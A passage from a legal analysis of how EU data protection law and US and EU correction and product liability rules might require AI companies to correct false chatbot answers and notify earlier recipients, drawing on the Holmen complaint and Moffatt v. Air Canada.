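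The Hamburg data protection authority's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) makes the best case that a model's weights contain no personal data. It explains that a model splits text into fragments, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and that training adjusts numbers that reflect how likely one fragment is to follow another. The EU's highest court has treated codes such as IP addresses and vehicle numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property, which a fragment like "ller" does not do.

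Researchers have made models reproduce personal details from their training data. The Hamburg authority replies that this usually takes deliberate attacks, expertise and access to the original data for comparison. Under EU case law, a way of identifying people doesn't count if it takes disproportionate effort.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, disagrees that this settles the matter for every model. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract the data from the model or to obtain it through queries, "intentionally or not". Regulators must judge each model separately. Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) also states that language models can reproduce personal information from their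 training data verbatim.

VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, takes a middle position. It compares the prompt to a key and asks whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that key in a given application. In its example, a user asks who heads the Swiss data protection authority and receives the name.

The EDPB has the better argument for facts that a model returns reliably. If a model gives the same person's name every time it is asked an ordinary question, it matters little that it stores the name as numbers. The argument is weaker for the false claim that Holmen had been convicted, because the model may have held only a tendency to invent crimes. Investigators could test this by asking the old model the same question in a few hundred new conversations, without search. If it kept describing the same murders, it would, for practical purposes, have stored the claim. If its answers varied, describing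 him as a burglar, a footballer or a politician, there would be no single false record to correct.

Meyerdierks and Jansen ask whether an invented statement about a real person in a model's output is personal data, since the model produced something new rather than copying a faulty record. They think it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. That seems right for a short story a user requested. But Holmen asked a factual question and received what looked like a factual biography, and OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't make that biography fiction. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, so a statement can't fall outside the law just because it is false.

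Even the Hamburg authority accepts that people can demand that outputs be corrected. Whether a developer must tell recipients about a correction therefore doesn't depend on the dispute about weights, because a ChatGPT user receives only the output. The dispute matters more for models that anyone can download. If those weights contain personal data, everyone who downloaded them is arguably a recipient under Article 19, and the developer may not know who they are. noyb similarly argues that Meta can hardly recall or update its Llama models once it has published them.

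The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package, which noyb opposes.

### Telling the recipients

Holmen is the only person known to have received the story about him. An employer or a neighbour might have asked ChatGPT the same question, but only OpenAI could find out. In a heading of its complaint, noyb asks the regulator to make OpenAI notify "all the recipients of the output", but the request under that heading mentions only the temporary limits on using his data. The GDPR lets regulators order such notices, so the Irish commission could still require them.

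Article 19 might not require OpenAI to notify earlier readers, because it applies only when the controller has corrected, erased or restricted data under the GDPR. A company that says it can't correct a model, and adds web search as a general improvement, could argue that it has made no correction to pass on. The better web search prevents false statements, the less reason anyone has to demand a formal correction, and without one, earlier readers aren't told that the statement was false.

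The other way to avoid the duty is the exception for impossible or disproportionate effort. Finding everyone who received a faulty account of the supplement trial could mean searching millions of conversations for differently worded answers. A search for "Arve Hjalmar Holmen" would be much easier, because few people share that name and every affected answer probably contains it. The exception would be more convincing for a common name like John Smith, because the search would also find many answers about other people.

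This exception also rewards companies for keeping poor records. A company must notify the recipients of an answer if its logs show who they are, but can say that this is impossible if it kept no logs. Regulators could reduce this advantage by asking whether the company could reasonably have kept the records, although the GDPR also prohibits companies from keeping personal data for longer than they need it.

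Article 19 entitles Holmen to know who the recipients are if he asks. The answer might reveal that a particular neighbour had looked him up, so the regulator would have to weigh his right against the neighbour's privacy. OpenAI could still correct the neighbour's belief by writing to them without telling Holmen who they are. The regulator would then only have to decide whether to give Holmen the name.

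If a controller must erase data it has made public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. This duty probably wouldn't apply to a private chat. If a user had published a link to the conversation, OpenAI could argue that the user had made it public.

### Three American rules for corrections that travel

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 19, but it does require corrections to reach earlier recipients in some fields.

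The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers credit bureaus, which compile reports on people for lenders, employers and landlords. A bureau must normally investigate a disputed item within 30 days and delete or change it if it is inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. If the item is deleted, section 611(d) lets the consumer name people who received it, and the bureau must notify them. The consumer can name anyone who received it in a report for employment purposes in the past two years, or for any other purpose in the past six months. To identify these people, consumers can ask the bureau, which must tell them who has recently obtained their reports.

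Clinical laboratories have a stricter duty. Under federal regulation 42 CFR 493.1291(k), a laboratory that finds an error in a reported result must promptly notify, and send a corrected report to, the person who ordered the test and, if applicable, the person using the result. It must also keep copies of both the original and corrected reports. Nobody has to request the correction, and paragraph (k) makes no exception for small errors or high costs. Laboratories can comply because every test begins with an order from a known person.

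The post-sale duty to warn comes from product liability, the law on harm caused by products. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, set it out in section 10 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A restatement is not legislation, and state courts differ on whether to follow it. Under section 10, a seller should warn people after a sale if four conditions hold:

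1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. The warning can reach them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

None of these rules was written for AI assistants. The table shows what each would require if a legislature applied it to the company behind the March answer.

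| What happened | Credit-report rule | Laboratory rule | Post-sale warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misreported the trial | Notice to anyone the patient names | Corrected answer to the patient | Warning if the mistake is dangerous |
| The recommended dose changed | No notice, since the March answer was right | No corrected answer, for the same reason | Warning if the old dose is dangerous |
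| The journal retracted the trial | Notice, since nobody can now verify the result | Unclear, since the answer described the paper accurately | Warning if relying on the trial is dangerous |
| Another trial disagrees | Notice that the claim is in dispute, if the patient requests it | No corrected answer, unless the first was one-sided | Warning if the new trial reveals a danger |

The credit-report rule handles retraction best, because it covers information that a bureau can no longer verify as well as information known to be false. It also suggests a way to reach the relative. The company doesn't know the relative exists, but the patient could ask it to send the correction to the relative's address. The patient must first learn of the retraction, so this rule works only with a notice to the patient.

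The six-month limit suits the supplement example, where the retraction comes three months after the answer. It would have worked badly for the real trial of apple cider vinegar, which the journal retracted about eighteen months after publication, because people who asked about the trial in the first year would have been outside the limit.

The laboratory rule is the best model for outright errors. The patient receives the right answer without asking, and the laboratory keeps the wrong one on record, so an investigator can later see what the patient relied on. But the rule only requires notifying the person who ordered the test and the person using the result, so a relative with a forwarded copy might not be told. The rule would also produce far too many notices if it applied to every small error by an AI assistant.

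The post-sale duty avoids that problem because it depends on the danger. If the supplement is useless but harmless, the patient has wasted some money, but the first condition isn't met and the company owes no warning. If the patient has replaced a prescribed medicine with the supplement, the risk may be substantial. The company can identify the patient from the account, the patient probably hasn't heard of the retraction, and a message could prompt them to call their doctor. The fourth condition depends largely on how much it costs to find the affected users, and finding them costs much less if the company recorded its sources.

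As with Article 19, a company could benefit from poor records, because it could say that it can't identify anyone or that the search would cost too much. The laboratory rule is better here because it requires the laboratory to keep the reports.

It is also uncertain whether an answer counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a US appeals court rejected product liability claims from two people who became severely ill after relying on a mushroom guide. The court reasoned that the ideas in a book are not a product, and distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. An assistant's advice on a supplement resembles the mushroom guide, but the software that generates the advice is more like a tool.

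### Liability after an update

A company that fixes its chatbot may still owe something to customers the chatbot has already misinformed. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy.

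According to the decision, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the discount. It argued that the correct policy was on another page of its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have trusted that page over the chatbot, and ordered compensation. The decision suggests that publishing the correct answer elsewhere is a poor defence against a claim by someone who relied on a chatbot's mistake. However, this was a small claim in one Canadian province, and the tribunal did not consider whether the airline should have contacted other customers.

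The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and its preamble lists AI systems as an example. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence.

Manufacturers could previously defend themselves by showing that a defect had probably not existed when they released the product. Under Article 11 of the new directive, they lose this defence if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, and the cause is within their control. A manufacturer that can still supply updates keeps control. Article 7 requires courts to consider the product's safety up to the time it leaves the manufacturer's control, and an assistant that runs on the company's own servers may never leave it.

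Suppose doctors discover in June that a supplement reacts dangerously with a common medicine, and an AI assistant is still recommending it in August to people who take that medicine. If a new user is injured, the company can't defend itself by showing that the advice was sound when the assistant launched.

The patient who asked in March is in a weaker position. An update in June would correct the assistant's later answers, but the patient might still be taking the supplement in August. The directive does not itself require companies to supply updates, and it has no provision on notifying people who received earlier answers. The patient's lawyer could argue that people are entitled to expect a warning from a company that can still reach them, but the courts have not yet decided this.

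The company could also rely on the preamble, under which information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. The patient would answer that the defect was in the software that selected and presented the information.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Wasted money and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves, so a patient whose only loss was the price of a useless supplement would get nothing. Holmen would at least have to show that the false story had caused him medically recognised psychological harm, and even then the directive would offer him money, not a correction sent to anyone who had read the story.
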